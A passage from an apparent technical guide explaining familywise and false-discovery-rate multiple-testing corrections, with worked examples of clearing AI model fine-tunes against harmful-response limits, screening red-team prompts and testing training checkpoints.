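For ten tests, b is 0.00512 instead of 0.005, and the developer still clears only A and B. Farzaneh and Simeone advise using the method only when independence is defensible. Variants of one model are not independent, and the gain is too small to justify debating the assumption.

Šidák's method is more useful for confidence intervals. Zbyněk Šidák proved in 1967 that for two-sided intervals around normally distributed estimates, it works however the estimates are correlated. To be 95% confident that all ten intervals contain their true values, the developer calculates each at the 99.49% level. Arawjo, who built the evalstats software package for small evaluations, recommends the method for comparing models on fewer than 100 items. In simulations, all the intervals contained the true differences at least 95% of the time on average, for every type of data and sample size.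 In the worst single setting, they did so 89.7% of the time. A method that estimated the correlation by resampling gave narrower intervals, but in its worst setting, on yes-or-no data, all the intervals contained the true differences only about 48% of the time.

### Holm and Hochberg

Holm's method avoids some of Bonferroni's unnecessary strictness. The developer sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with a/m, the second with a/(m − 1), the third with a/(m − 2) and so on. It stops at the first p-value above its threshold and clears only the fine-tunes before that point.

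In the example, A passes (0.001 against 0.005), B passes (0.004 against 0.0056) and C just passes (0.006 against 0.00625). D fails because 0.012 is above 0.0071, so the developer stops there.

Relaxing the threshold after each success still keeps the probability of clearing any unsafe fine-tune at or below a. When the developer clears an unsafe fine-tune for the first time, every fine-tune it cleared earlier was safe. All m₀ unsafe ones had therefore yet to be cleared, so the threshold was a/m₀ or lower. A false clearance can therefore happen only if at least one of the m₀ unsafe fine-tunes has a p-value of a/m₀ or less. By the union bound, the probability of this is at most m₀ × a/m₀ = a.

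Holm's method rejects every null hypothesis that Bonferroni rejects, and sometimes more, without extra assumptions. Bonferroni remains useful for planning because the developer knows each comparison's threshold before collecting data.

A developer can also report Holm-adjusted p-values, which readers can compare directly with 0.05. Holm's method multiplies the smallest p-value by 10, the next by 9 and so on, then raises any result lower than the one before it to match. This gives 0.010, 0.036, 0.048 and 0.084 for A to D. Raising results in this way can give different comparisons the same adjusted value. In Chandrahas's ranking of nine models, the three gaps that were not significant ranged from 0.8 to 1.3 points, but all had an adjusted p-value of 0.065. Chandrahas therefore warns against reading adjusted p-values as precise measures of the evidence for each comparison.

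Hochberg's method uses the same thresholds but starts from the largest p-value. The developer works downwards until one meets its threshold, then clears that fine-tune and all those with smaller p-values. Here, J down to D all miss their thresholds and C meets its threshold, so Hochberg clears the same three fine-tunes as Holm. The two methods can differ, though. If there were only two fine-tunes, with p-values of 0.040 and 0.045, Holm would clear neither because 0.040 is above 0.025, while Hochberg would clear both because 0.045 is below 0.05.

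Hochberg's method has this extra power, but its guarantee requires the p-values to be independent or to have a particular kind of positive dependence, as Farzaneh and Simeone note. That is plausible when fine-tunes answer the same prompts and are each compared with a fixed limit, but not when they are compared with each other. If B's measured harm rate is too high by chance, A's safety advantage over B will look too large and B's advantage over C will look too small. Because these errors go in opposite directions, Holm is the safer choice for these comparisons.

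### Choosing freely among the cleared variants

Holm leaves the developer with A, B and C, but it wants to release only one. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, show that it can pick whichever it likes. Their framework has three steps:

1. List the candidate settings or variants, and give each the null hypothesis that its risk is above the limit.
2. Calculate a valid p-value for each from data that played no part in training it.
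3. Apply any method that controls the familywise error rate at level a, and keep every candidate that it clears.

Their main theorem says that, with probability at least 1 − a, every candidate in the cleared set is within the limit:

P(every cleared variant is within the limit) ≥ 1 − a

The cleared set contains an unsafe variant only if the method makes at least one false positive, which happens with probability at most a. Otherwise the whole set is safe, so any variant chosen from it is safe, however it is chosen.

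The developer could therefore release B because it is the most helpful of the three or the cheapest to run. It may even measure helpfulness on the same prompts it used for the safety test. Without the correction, a developer that picked the most helpful of the seven fine-tunes that passed might choose one that passed by luck. Methods that control the false discovery rate, such as Benjamini-Hochberg, do not allow a free choice either, because they accept that some cleared variants may be unsafe, and the developer could choose one of those.

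Farzaneh and Simeone illustrate the difference with a simple classifier. They repeatedly split a dataset, chose one setting of the classifier each time and checked that setting's error rate on separate data. The error rate had to be at most 20% in at least 90% of repetitions. The corrected procedure met this requirement, but choosing the setting with the lowest measured error did not.

The same approach can handle several limits at once. If a variant has to be safe in each of seven languages, the developer can use an intersection-union test, which takes the largest of the seven p-values as the variant's p-value, and then apply Holm across variants.

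The guarantee limits how often the whole procedure makes an error, not the chance that a particular cleared set contains one. If all ten fine-tunes are over the limit, the procedure will clear something at most 5% of the time, but any clearance will be wrong. A developer with good reason to think most of its variants are unsafe should therefore be suspicious of a lone clearance. The guarantee also covers only prompts like those in the test, and the chosen variant's measured rate is still subject to the winner's curse.

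### Testing in a planned order

When the developer needs only one safe variant, fixed-sequence testing may work better. The developer lists the fine-tunes before seeing the test data, most promising first, and tests each in that order at the full 5% level. It stops at the first fine-tune that fails and clears only those before it.

The developer does not need to divide the 5% threshold by ten. The developer cannot make any false clearance without clearing the first unsafe fine-tune on the list, and the probability of that is at most 5%. If the developer does not clear it, testing stops, so no later fine-tune can cause an error.

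Suppose earlier development tests suggest the order B, A, D, C, F, H, E, G, I, J. The first five have p-values below 0.05, so the developer clears them and then stops at H, whose p-value is 0.20. The developer cannot clear E or G, although both have p-values below 0.05. Clearing five is still better than the three cleared with Holm's method, but if H had come first, the developer would have cleared none.

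Angelopoulos and colleagues report that this method has much more power than Bonferroni. It works especially well when risk changes fairly steadily with one setting, such as the threshold at which a safety filter blocks a response. The developer can start with the strictest threshold and loosen it until a test fails.

A developer that is unsure which order to test in can start several sequences and divide the 5% among them. If B, A, D, C, F and H came from one training method and E, G, I and J from another, it could run a separate sequence for each group at 2.5%. It would clear B, A, D and C from the first group and stop at F (0.028), then clear E from the second and stop at G (0.045). It would again clear five in total, but a single bad fine-tune would now stop testing only in its own group.

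Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe a more general scheme, graphical testing, developed by Bretz, Maurer, Brannath and Posch. Each hypothesis starts with a share of the 5%. When the developer rejects one, its share moves to others according to rules fixed in advance. Fixed-sequence testing gives the whole 5% to the first hypothesis and, after each rejection, moves all of it to the next. Holm's method gives each of ten hypotheses 0.5% and divides each freed share equally among those that remain, which is why B's threshold is 0.5% plus a ninth of 0.5%, or 0.56%. A developer can also combine the two, for example by giving its favourite most of the 5% and dividing that share among the others only if the favourite passes.

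Developers can use development data to choose the order in which they test candidates. Farzaneh and Simeone describe Pareto testing, which drops any candidate that another beats on every objective, such as safety and helpfulness. It then orders the rest and tests them in sequence. The tests must use separate data, because otherwise variants that scored well by chance would be tested earlier.

### Comparing variants with a baseline or with each other

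The methods so far work for any set of p-values. Two older methods gain power from knowing exactly how the tests are related.

Dunnett's test, from 1955, compares several variants with one baseline, such as the model already in use. All the comparisons share the baseline's measurement error, so if the baseline happened to do badly in the test, every variant will look better by comparison. When all the groups are the same size and equally variable, this shared error gives each pair of comparisons a correlation of 0.5. Dunnett calculated how large the biggest difference is likely to be by chance under that correlation. For ten one-sided comparisons with large samples, a p-value has to be below about 0.0071 to count as significant, compared with 0.005 under Bonferroni. If the ten p-values above came from comparisons with a current model, A, B and C would count as improvements under Dunnett's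 test.

The baseline's error enters every comparison, so measuring the baseline more precisely improves them all. If each model gets a separate set of prompts, a common rule is to give the baseline √m times as many prompts as each of the m variants, or about three times as many when there are ten variants.

Tukey's test compares all pairs of variants. Ten fine-tunes form 45 pairs, and the largest gap is always between the highest and lowest scores. Tukey worked out the distribution of that gap when all the true averages are equal. A developer who calls a difference real only when it exceeds the 95th percentile of this distribution has a 5% chance of any false positive. If each fine-tune answers 1,000 separate requests and complies with about 10% of them, two fine-tunes must differ by about 4.2 percentage points to count as different under Tukey's test, compared with 4.4 under Bonferroni and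 2.6 with no correction.

Mandujano Reyes points out that Tukey's test is exact only when every model has the same amount of data and the errors are independent and identically distributed. When questions come in related groups or some models have missing results, the test is only approximate, and Holm or Bonferroni gives a firmer guarantee.

Shaffer's method improves on Holm for pairwise comparisons by using only the logical relations between them. Once the developer has shown that A differs from B, at most 36 of the remaining 44 pairs can be equal, which happens if nine of the ten fine-tunes are the same and one is different. The next threshold is therefore 0.05/36 instead of Holm's 0.05/44.

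In Mandujano Reyes's simulation of four equally good models, Bonferroni reduced the familywise error rate of the pairwise tests from 19.2% to 4.2%. An analysis of variance, a single test of whether the four models differed at all, had an error rate of 5.2%. Mandujano Reyes recommends running this overall test first and then corrected tests of the pairs. The pairwise tests must still be corrected because if one of ten models is much worse than the rest, the overall test will almost always be significant, and uncorrected tests among the other nine could produce many false positives.

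When a result is close to the corrected cutoff, whether it passes can depend on the choice of statistical model. When Mandujano Reyes reanalysed the six real models' answers with a slightly different statistical model, one of the three pairs that had been significant after correction no longer was, because its p-value of 0.0034 was just above the cutoff of 0.0033. Both analyses are defensible, so a developer should choose between them before looking at the results.

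### Learning the correlation from shared items

Dunnett's and Tukey's methods assume a particular pattern of correlation between comparisons. When every variant answers the same prompts, a developer can estimate the correlations from the data instead.

The Westfall-Young method sets the threshold by shuffling the results. The developer puts them in a table with one row per prompt and one column per variant. If all the variants are equally safe, it makes no difference which result in a row belongs to which variant. The developer therefore shuffles the results within each row at random, recalculates all the p-values and records the smallest. Several thousand shuffles show how small the smallest p-value tends to be by luck, and the developer sets the threshold so that the smallest p-value is at or below it in only 5% of them. Results never move between rows, so a prompt that most variants fail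 still has mostly failures after the shuffle.

Shuffling suits the question of whether variants differ from each other. It does not suit the question of whether each one is below a fixed limit, because that null hypothesis does not make the variants interchangeable. The Romano-Wolf method can handle this by resampling prompts instead:

1. Draw a new set of prompts at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and keep all ten fine-tunes' results on each prompt together.
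2. Measure how far each fine-tune's harm rate in the new set falls below its rate in the original set, divide by its standard error, and record the largest of the ten values.
3. Repeat several thousand times, and take the 95th percentile of those largest values as the threshold.
4. Clear every fine-tune whose real results are further below the limit than this, also measured in standard errors.
5. Repeat the calculation with only the remaining fine-tunes, and stop when no more pass.

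The gain depends on how strongly the tests are correlated. If the results are normally distributed and every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.5, the first threshold is equivalent to a p-value of about 0.0071, and the developer clears A, B and C. At a correlation of 0.8, the first threshold is about 0.013, and the developer also clears D.

Arawjo compared eleven ways of handling p-values, from no correction to full resampling. The simulations covered 3 to 20 models and tests of 15 to 1,000 items. Power here means how often a method found that the truly best model differed from every other one. Some of the results, averaged over all the settings, were:

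| Method | Familywise error rate, yes-or-no data | Power, yes-or-no data | Power, continuous scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 2.3% | 21.0% | 39.3% |
| Holm | 2.3% | 21.9% | 40.5% |
| Shaffer | 2.3% | 22.8% | 41.6% |
| Romano-Wolf | 3.5% | 22.8% | 41.5% |
| Westfall-Young | 4.6% | 22.9% | 41.6% |
| Friedman-Nemenyi | 0.0% | 7.8% | 36.4% |

The choice among the first five made little difference. Resampling's familywise error rate came closer to the permitted 5%, but its power was only about two percentage points higher than Bonferroni's and no higher than that of Shaffer's much simpler method. The Friedman-Nemenyi test, which machine learning researchers have long used to compare models by rank, was far too conservative on yes-or-no data.

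Arawjo recommends Romano-Wolf for tests with at least 30 items and Shaffer for smaller ones. On real yes-or-no data, Romano-Wolf had a familywise error rate of 7.8% with 10 items and 2.5% with 30. Westfall-Young reached 6.9% in one setting with 50 items and took almost 40 times as long to run.

Arawjo makes an exception when any model has fewer than five results of the rarer kind, because Romano-Wolf can then produce too many false positives and Shaffer is the better choice. This exception is important for safety tests, where a good fine-tune may give only two or three harmful responses to several hundred prompts, or none. If it gives none, every resample will also contain none, and the estimated uncertainty about its harm rate will wrongly be zero. Exact binomial p-values with Holm's method are safer for clearing variants with very low harm rates.

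Resampling also needs enough repetitions. As Chandrahas notes, a p-value from B random shuffles cannot be lower than 1/(B + 1). With 1,000 shuffles, the lowest possible value is about 0.001. If a developer applied Bonferroni to 100 such tests, each would need a p-value of 0.0005 or lower, so none of them could pass.

### Finding the best of many

Developers sometimes claim that one variant is the best. Confidence intervals for each variant's score do not test this claim, because it depends on all the scores at once.

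A method called multiple comparisons with the best tests which variants could be the best. The developer compares each variant with all the others and removes it if any of them is significantly better, after correcting for the number of others. The remaining variants form a confidence set, which contains the true best at least 95% of the time. Only removing the true best counts as an error, and with ten variants, nine others could wrongly appear better than it. The developer therefore corrects for 9 comparisons rather than for all 45 pairs.

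*The Leaderboard Lottery*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, applied this method to simulated data that matched a public ranking, the Open LLM Leaderboard v2. When the simulation drew new sets of prompts, the model that ranked first was truly the best 0 to 58% of the time, depending on the task. The 95% confidence sets contained 8 to 35 models.

A model that narrowly beats the true best by luck may be almost as good, so choosing it may do little harm. But when 35 variants remain possible winners, the test gives little basis for calling any of them the best. A developer could choose among them on other grounds, such as cost. If it needs to know which is safest, it has to run a larger test.

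### The cost in power

The main objection to familywise methods is that they miss too many real effects. Bonferroni clears two of the ten fine-tunes, compared with seven without a correction, and some of the five it leaves out are probably safe. For example, with a limit of 10% and 400 requests, a Bonferroni correction for ten fine-tunes cuts the chance of passing for a fine-tune with a true rate of 6% from 87% to about 55%.

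More data can make up for this, and the amount needed for each fine-tune rises slowly with the number of tests. About 700 requests per fine-tune would bring the chance of passing back to 88% with ten fine-tunes, and about 1,000 would do so with a hundred. The total still grows because every fine-tune needs its own responses, but generating them often takes little compute compared with training another model. Collecting more data is harder when people have to grade each response or take part in the test.

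Paired tests on shared items also recover some power when developers compare variants with each other. In Mandujano Reyes's data, accounting for the shared questions cut the standard error of a difference between two models from 1.57 to 1.30 percentage points. Matching that precision without pairing would have taken about 46% more questions. Pairing did not change how many pairs of models differed significantly, but it strengthened the overall evidence that the six models differed, lowering the p-value from 0.013 to 0.0005. It does not help a developer show that a single variant is below a fixed limit, because there is no second score to subtract.

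The easiest remedy is to plan fewer tests. If the developer had used development data to narrow the ten fine-tunes to five, and these were A to E, Holm's thresholds would start at 0.05/5 = 0.01 and rise to 0.05, and all five would pass. The shortlist has to come from data separate from the test data. A developer that ran all ten tests, kept the five smallest p-values and divided by five would be testing ten fine-tunes at the 1% level, with up to a 10% chance of a false clearance.

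## False discovery rate methods, which limit the share of errors

Familywise methods get stricter as the number of tests grows. A developer sorting prompts or shortlisting fine-tunes for study can often accept some errors, as long as they make up a small share of its findings. False discovery rate (FDR) methods limit that share on average. They usually find more than familywise methods do, but they give much weaker protection to a developer that will release only one of the variants it clears.

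### The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure

Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, gave a simple procedure for m tests at level a:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Starting with the largest and working down, compare the i-th smallest p-value with i × a/m.
3. Stop at the first p-value that is at or below its threshold. Clear that variant and every variant with a smaller p-value.

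The table applies this at the 5% level to the ten fine-tunes from the familywise example. It also gives the thresholds for Holm's method and for Benjamini-Yekutieli, a stricter FDR method explained below.

| Fine-tune | p-value | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg | Benjamini-Yekutieli |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.001 | 0.0050 | 0.005 | 0.0017 |
| B | 0.004 | 0.0056 | 0.010 | 0.0034 |
| C | 0.006 | 0.0063 | 0.015 | 0.0051 |
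| D | 0.012 | 0.0071 | 0.020 | 0.0068 |
| E | 0.019 | 0.0083 | 0.025 | 0.0085 |
| F | 0.028 | 0.0100 | 0.030 | 0.0102 |
| G | 0.045 | 0.0125 | 0.035 | 0.0119 |
| H | 0.20 | 0.0167 | 0.040 | 0.0137 |
| I | 0.45 | 0.0250 | 0.045 | 0.0154 |
| J | 0.80 | 0.0500 | 0.050 | 0.0171 |
| Number cleared | | 3 | 6 | 1 |

J, I, H and G miss their Benjamini-Hochberg thresholds. F meets its threshold, so the developer clears six, A to F, compared with three under Holm and two under Bonferroni. If E's p-value had been 0.027, it would have missed its threshold of 0.025, but the developer would still have cleared E because F passed.

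The thresholds come from an estimate of the share of clearances that are false. A developer that tests m variants and clears every one with a p-value of t or less would make at most m × t false clearances on average. Dividing m × t by the number of variants cleared gives a rough estimate of that share. A cutoff at F's p-value gives 10 × 0.028/6, or 4.7%, while a cutoff at G's gives 10 × 0.045/7, or 6.4%. The procedure uses the largest cutoff that keeps the estimate at or below 5%.

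This is not yet a proof, because the developer chooses the cutoff after seeing the p-values. Wang (2022), in *Elementary proofs of several results on false discovery rate*, gives a short one for independent tests. Take one unsafe fine-tune, and let r be the number of fine-tunes that the procedure would clear if this one's p-value were zero. The procedure clears the unsafe fine-tune exactly when its real p-value is at or below r × a/m, and it then clears r fine-tunes in total. Only the other p-values affect r, so under independence the chance of this is at most r × a/m. When it happens, the unsafe fine-tune makes up 1/r of the clearances. Its average contribution to the false share is therefore at most

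(1/r) × (r × a/m) = a/m

The r cancels out, so the number of other clearances makes no difference. Adding up the contributions of all m₀ unsafe fine-tunes gives

FDR ≤ (m₀/m) × a

If seven of the ten fine-tunes are unsafe, the FDR is at most 3.5%. In safety tests it will often be lower, because counts of harmful responses are whole numbers and many unsafe variants are well above the limit rather than exactly at it. Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001) proved that the bound holds in both cases in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing Under Dependency*.

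False discovery rate methods detect more real effects than familywise methods, and the gain grows with the number of tests and the number of real effects. In Benjamini and Hochberg's simulations of 32 tests that all had real effects, Bonferroni detected 42% of the effects and the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure detected 65%. With four tests, two of which had real effects, the figures were 62% and 70%. In *Multiple Testing*, Hemerik (2026) applied both approaches to 279 p-values from data on property sales and got 36 significant results with Holm's method and 58 with Benjamini-Hochberg.

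The procedure needs all the p-values at once, so checkpoints that arrive one at a time during training call for other versions.

### When the tests are related

Variants that answer the same prompts are not independent, so the proof above does not cover them. Benjamini and Yekutieli proved the same bound under a weaker condition called positive regression dependence on a subset (PRDS). Roughly, the higher an unsafe variant's p-value is, the higher the other p-values must tend to be. Formally, let D be any set of outcomes that an outcome never leaves when some of its p-values rise. For every unsafe variant i, the probability

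P(the p-values fall in D | pᵢ ≤ x)

must never decrease as x increases.

One-sided tests with normally distributed results meet this condition if no unsafe variant's result is negatively correlated with any other result. The safe variants' results can be correlated with each other in any way. Tests of variants against a fixed limit plausibly qualify, because an unusually easy set of prompts lowers every variant's measured harm rate. One-sided comparisons with a shared baseline also qualify in the standard normal model, because the baseline's error shifts them all in the same direction.

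Sharing prompts does not guarantee a positive correlation, though. Suppose fine-tune A fails mostly on enciphered requests and fine-tune B mostly on requests in plain language. A sample that by chance contains more plain-language requests will make A look safer and B look more dangerous. A developer can look for this problem by checking whether each pair of variants tends to fail on the same prompts, and can reduce it by fixing the number of prompts of each type in advance.

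Comparisons between all pairs of variants do not meet the condition, for the same reason they poorly suit Hochberg's method. Simulations suggested that Benjamini-Hochberg worked anyway, but Benjamini and Yekutieli had no proof. *False Discovery Control for Pairwise Comparisons* (2017) later gave a proof under weak assumptions, counting a difference declared in the wrong direction as an error. The result is asymptotic, so it offers less assurance for ten variants than for a very large set.

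For tests that may be related in any way, Benjamini and Yekutieli proposed dividing the level a by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m before running the usual procedure. For ten tests, this sum is 2.93, so the 5% level becomes 1.7% and only A passes.

To see where the sum comes from, divide the range from 0 to a into m slots of width a/m. An unsafe fine-tune exactly at the limit has a p-value in any given slot with probability a/m. The ordinary procedure can clear a fine-tune in slot j only if it clears at least j in total, so the unsafe one makes up at most 1/j of the clearances. In the worst case, the total is exactly j every time. Adding up the slots then gives an average contribution of

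(a/m) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m)

Such a pattern is very unlikely in practice. Benjamini and Yekutieli call the distribution that reaches the bound when every null hypothesis is true "quite bizarre". *Conditional calibration for false discovery rate control under dependence* (2020) notes that protecting against it typically reduces power a good deal.

Benjamini-Yekutieli can clear fewer fine-tunes than Bonferroni, even though it tolerates some errors and Bonferroni tolerates none. Bonferroni's threshold is 0.005 for every fine-tune, regardless of the other results. Benjamini-Hochberg's thresholds rise with the number of clearances, so an unfavourable pattern of dependence between the tests can push the false discovery rate above its limit. Benjamini-Yekutieli prevents this by dividing every threshold by 2.93, which puts the lowest ones below Bonferroni's. Its i-th threshold is higher than Bonferroni's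 only if i is greater than the divisor, which grows with the number of tests. That takes at least three clearances among 10 tests, six among 100 and eight among 1,000.

A developer who has few variants and doubts that the test results are positively dependent should therefore use Holm's method. It keeps the familywise error rate at or below 5% under any dependence, and the FDR is never larger than the familywise error rate. The developer has to choose the method before seeing the results, because the guarantee would not hold if they ran both and kept the longer list.

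### E-values

E-values are another way to handle dependence. An e-value is a measure of evidence that is never negative and averages at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true, so a large value is evidence against the null. It is like the payout from a one-dollar bet against the null, at odds that are fair or worse for the bettor if the null is true.

Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, adapted Benjamini-Hochberg to e-values and called the result e-BH. The developer sorts the e-values from largest to smallest and finds the largest k for which the k-th e-value is at least m/(k × a). The developer then clears the k variants with the largest e-values.

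This keeps the FDR at or below (m₀/m) × a under any dependence, with no extra divisor. If the developer clears k variants, each has an e-value of at least m/(k × a), so 1/k is at most a/m times that e-value. Each false clearance adds 1/k to the false share. An unsafe variant's e-value averages at most 1, so the variant adds at most a/m to the false share on average. The average of a sum equals the sum of the averages whether or not the tests are related, so the m₀ unsafe variants together add at most (m₀/m) × a on average.

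A developer might test 20 variants against a 1% limit on harmful responses. The developer can give a variant an e-value of 1/0.99^n if it produces no harmful responses to n independent prompts, and zero otherwise. If only one variant passes, it needs an e-value of 20/0.05 = 400, which takes 597 prompts, the same as under Bonferroni. If ten pass, each needs an e-value of only 40, which takes 368 prompts.

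E-BH does much worse when a developer converts ordinary p-values into e-values. One valid conversion, 1/√p − 1, gives fine-tune A an e-value of about 31. A would need an e-value of 200 to pass alone, and none of the ten passes. Even with e-values designed for the purpose, e-BH is often too cautious. *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) notes that e-BH's actual FDR is often far below the target and proposes a way to recover some power. According to *Active multiple testing with proxy p-values and e-values* (2025), every procedure that controls the FDR is a version of e-BH with suitable e-values. The main difficulty is finding good e-values for a particular test.

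E-values also suit a developer that wants to drop some variants after seeing the results. If it drops six of ten for any reason, it can run e-BH on the other four at 5% × 4/10 = 2% and keep the original guarantee. Doing the same with Benjamini-Hochberg is valid only under further conditions on how the tests are related and how the developer chose which variants to drop.

### What the average leaves open

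The FDR is an average over many repetitions of the whole testing process, and the false share in any one batch can be much higher. Benjamini and Hochberg explain that no method can control the share in every batch, because if every fine-tune is unsafe, even one clearance makes the false share 100%. Positive correlation between test results makes the false share vary more from batch to batch, because false clearances then tend to occur in the same batches.

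A low average does limit how often bad batches occur. With an FDR of 5%, half or more of the clearances can be false in at most 10% of batches. Hemerik also describes methods with a firmer guarantee, which give a lower bound on the number of real effects in every possible subset of the tests. With 95% confidence, these bounds all hold at once, so a researcher can choose a subset after seeing the results.

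Hemerik applied one of these methods to 4,088 p-values from a study of riboflavin production. The corresponding familywise method found 54 real effects, while the bounds showed that at least 90 of the 100 smallest p-values reflected real effects. The same method adds less for the ten fine-tunes. If the tests are positively dependent, it establishes only that at least three of the six fine-tunes cleared by Benjamini-Hochberg are below the limit.

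The average is also a poor guide to the one variant that a developer finally picks. Suppose a developer tests 100 fine-tunes, of which 70 are unsafe, and clears 25 at the 5% level. The FDR is at most 70% of 5%, or 3.5%, so a round like this will contain up to about 0.9 false clearances on average. *Multiple Testing, Multiple Comparisons* explains the FDR as the probability that a randomly picked positive is noise, so a developer that released one of the 25 at random would have about a 3.5% chance of releasing an unsafe one.

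But developers do not pick at random. If safety training reduces capability, the unsafe fine-tunes may also be the more capable ones. In the extreme case, a developer that releases the most capable fine-tune on its list releases an unsafe one whenever the list contains any. If the 70 unsafe fine-tunes are all exactly at the limit and their results are independent, this happens about 59% of the time. With a familywise method at the 5% level, it would happen at most 5% of the time, however the developer chose.

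Whether a variant passes also depends on which other variants are tested with it. Fine-tune G failed with a p-value of 0.045. Suppose the developer adds 30 fine-tunes that refuse every request, which gives them p-values close to zero. G's p-value is now the 37th smallest of 40, so its threshold rises to 0.046 and it passes. The share of false passes among the 37 may well be small, but the developer has learned nothing new about G. Of the original ten, Holm's method would still pass only A, B and C.

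Something similar happens in Benjamini and Hochberg's own example, a trial of two heart attack treatments with 15 outcomes. The p-value for a reduction in deaths was 0.0095, which misses the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0033 but meets the Benjamini-Hochberg threshold of 0.0133. The second threshold was higher partly because three other results, on allergic reactions and bleeding, were very strong. This is reasonable for judging the treatment as a whole, but it matters to someone who cares only about deaths that evidence about allergies helped make the result significant.

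### Which method for which decision

| Decision | Main concern | Suitable method |
|---|---|---|
| Clearing one model for release | Any false clearance | Holm or another familywise method |
| Choosing fine-tunes for closer study | Too many poor candidates on the shortlist | Benjamini-Hochberg |
| Sorting thousands of red-team prompts | Missing prompts that work | Benjamini-Hochberg, perhaps at a level above 5% |
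| Mapping which behaviours changed | Too many wrong entries on the map | Benjamini-Hochberg, with Holm to mark the surest results |

**Clearing a model for release.** The people who developed FDR methods recommend familywise control for decisions like clearing a model for release. Benjamini and Hochberg say it matters when someone compares several new treatments with a standard and will choose one of those that pass. Benjamini and Yekutieli say the same about recommending one treatment based on a single experiment.

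Controlling the FDR is easiest to justify when a developer releases hundreds of low-risk fine-tunes to separate customers. If an unsafe model does limited harm and the developer can withdraw it quickly, the total harm depends mostly on how many are unsafe, and a small share may be acceptable. That argument fails if a single unsafe model could do catastrophic harm.

When developers shortlist fine-tunes for closer study, a false positive wastes some staff time, while a familywise method might leave out most of the good candidates. Benjamini and Hochberg give the example of screening chemicals for drug development, where the aim is to find many candidates without burdening the next phase with false leads.

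Strict methods can also discourage people from correcting for multiple testing at all. Benjamini and Yekutieli think the loss of power has led many researchers to skip the correction. They cite a cancer trial with 18 outcomes, which reported six p-values below 0.05 as significant without correction. Hochberg's familywise method would have kept two of them, and Benjamini-Hochberg would have kept four.

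FDR results can also depend less on how researchers define a family. Benjamini and Yekutieli reanalysed a disputed study of low-level lead exposure in children, which had 35 outcomes in three groups. With Hochberg's method, they found six effects when they corrected within each group but only two when they corrected for all 35 outcomes together. With Benjamini-Hochberg, they found nine either way. However, adding 30 sure successes to a family can change FDR results, as the example of G shows.

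**Sorting red-team prompts.** Red-team prompts are attempts to provoke harmful behaviour. Suppose a developer tries 5,000 of them 20 times each on a model that responds harmfully 1% of the time by default. Unknown to the developer, 200 of the prompts raise the rate to 20%. Bonferroni at the 5% level requires at least five harmful responses in 20 tries to flag a prompt, so it will find about 74 of the 200. Benjamini-Hochberg at the same level will typically require only three, so it will find about 159, along with about five false positives.

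Independence is easier to defend here than for variants tested on shared prompts. Each null hypothesis concerns one prompt on one fixed model, so the noise comes from sampling responses, which the developer can do separately for each prompt. In other sorting tasks, a developer might look for unusual prompts by comparing each new one with a shared reference set of ordinary prompts. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows that p-values calculated in a standard way from such a set meet the PRDS condition, so Benjamini-Hochberg remains valid.

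Drug safety researchers face a similar problem. A clinical trial may record hundreds of kinds of adverse event, so uncorrected tests produce many false alarms, while a familywise correction can hide a real side effect. In 2004 the statisticians Devan Mehrotra and Joseph Heyse proposed grouping the events by body system and applying FDR corrections between and within the groups. An AI developer could similarly group harmful behaviours by policy area. The leniency of FDR control is useful here because a positive result signals danger rather than safety.

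A developer checking which of several hundred behaviours changed after training can tolerate a few wrong entries if the overall picture is right. *Talent or Luck?* (Raj, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) studied whether language models attribute people's successes and failures to effort and ability or to luck and task difficulty. It used Benjamini-Hochberg for the main analysis and Holm as a stricter check. In one set of 600 tests, covering 15 nationalities on a single model, 478 results were significant without correction, 472 with Benjamini-Hochberg and 372 with Holm.

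Benjamini-Hochberg removed so few results because most of the p-values were small, which raised its cutoff to about 0.039. With either correction, the tests still measured only whether a model favours one type of explanation at all when describing a given group. If a model did so equally for every nationality, every test could still be significant. A claim of bias between groups needs tests that compare the groups.

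In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) used Benjamini-Hochberg alone. They wrote 100 series of seven statements, each describing a better outcome than the one before, and had models choose between these and other statements. For each model and series, they tested whether a statement's place in the series helped predict the model's choices. After correction within each model, about 95% of the series passed this test.

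The p-values came from 200 random shuffles, so none could validly be lower than about 0.005, and no series could have passed a Bonferroni correction for 100 tests. Benjamini-Hochberg can still pass series if at least ten have the lowest possible p-value. But a series could pass with only a loose trend. The models' preferences rose through all seven statements without a reversal in only about 60% of comparisons.

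### Screening first and confirming on fresh data

A developer can use an FDR method to draw up a shortlist and a familywise method to decide what to release. Suppose it tests 100 fine-tunes on 437 prompts each, with a 1% limit on harmful responses, and 25 of them give no harmful responses. Each of the 25 has a p-value just under 0.0125, so all 25 pass Benjamini-Hochberg at the 5% level. The developer then picks the five most useful and tests them on fresh prompts with a Bonferroni correction. To pass, each needs 459 prompts with no harmful responses.

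The two stages take 43,700 and 2,295 prompts, or 45,995 in total. Testing all 100 fine-tunes once with a Bonferroni correction would take 757 prompts each, or 75,700 in total. The second stage also removes the danger of choosing finalists by capability, because even if all five are unsafe, the developer has at most a 5% chance of clearing any of them.

This protection comes entirely from the fresh prompts in the second stage, so it holds even if the first-stage tests violated the PRDS condition. The FDR correction at the first stage only helps keep poor candidates off the shortlist. The protection is lost if the developer pools the two sets of results, because the developer used the first set to choose the finalists.

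The two-stage approach needs more care when the aim is to find dangerous variants. Any that the screen misses never reach the second test, so the developer should screen at a lenient level, perhaps 20%.

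## Testing repeatedly during training and development

During training, developers test checkpoints as they arrive, without knowing how many tests they will run in total. They therefore need a way of dividing up the permitted error that doesn't depend on that number. A worse problem is that early test results influence what the developer builds next, which can make later p-values wrong. Testing every checkpoint on fresh prompts avoids this second problem, but the number of tests is still unknown.

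### Budgeting for an unknown number of tests

A developer that doesn't know how many tests to correct for can't use equal Bonferroni levels, but it can fix an endless list of levels that add up to a. One such list gives the t-th test the level

6a / (π²t²)

The total is a because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to π²/6. So the familywise error rate stays at or below a, no matter how many checkpoints the developer tests.

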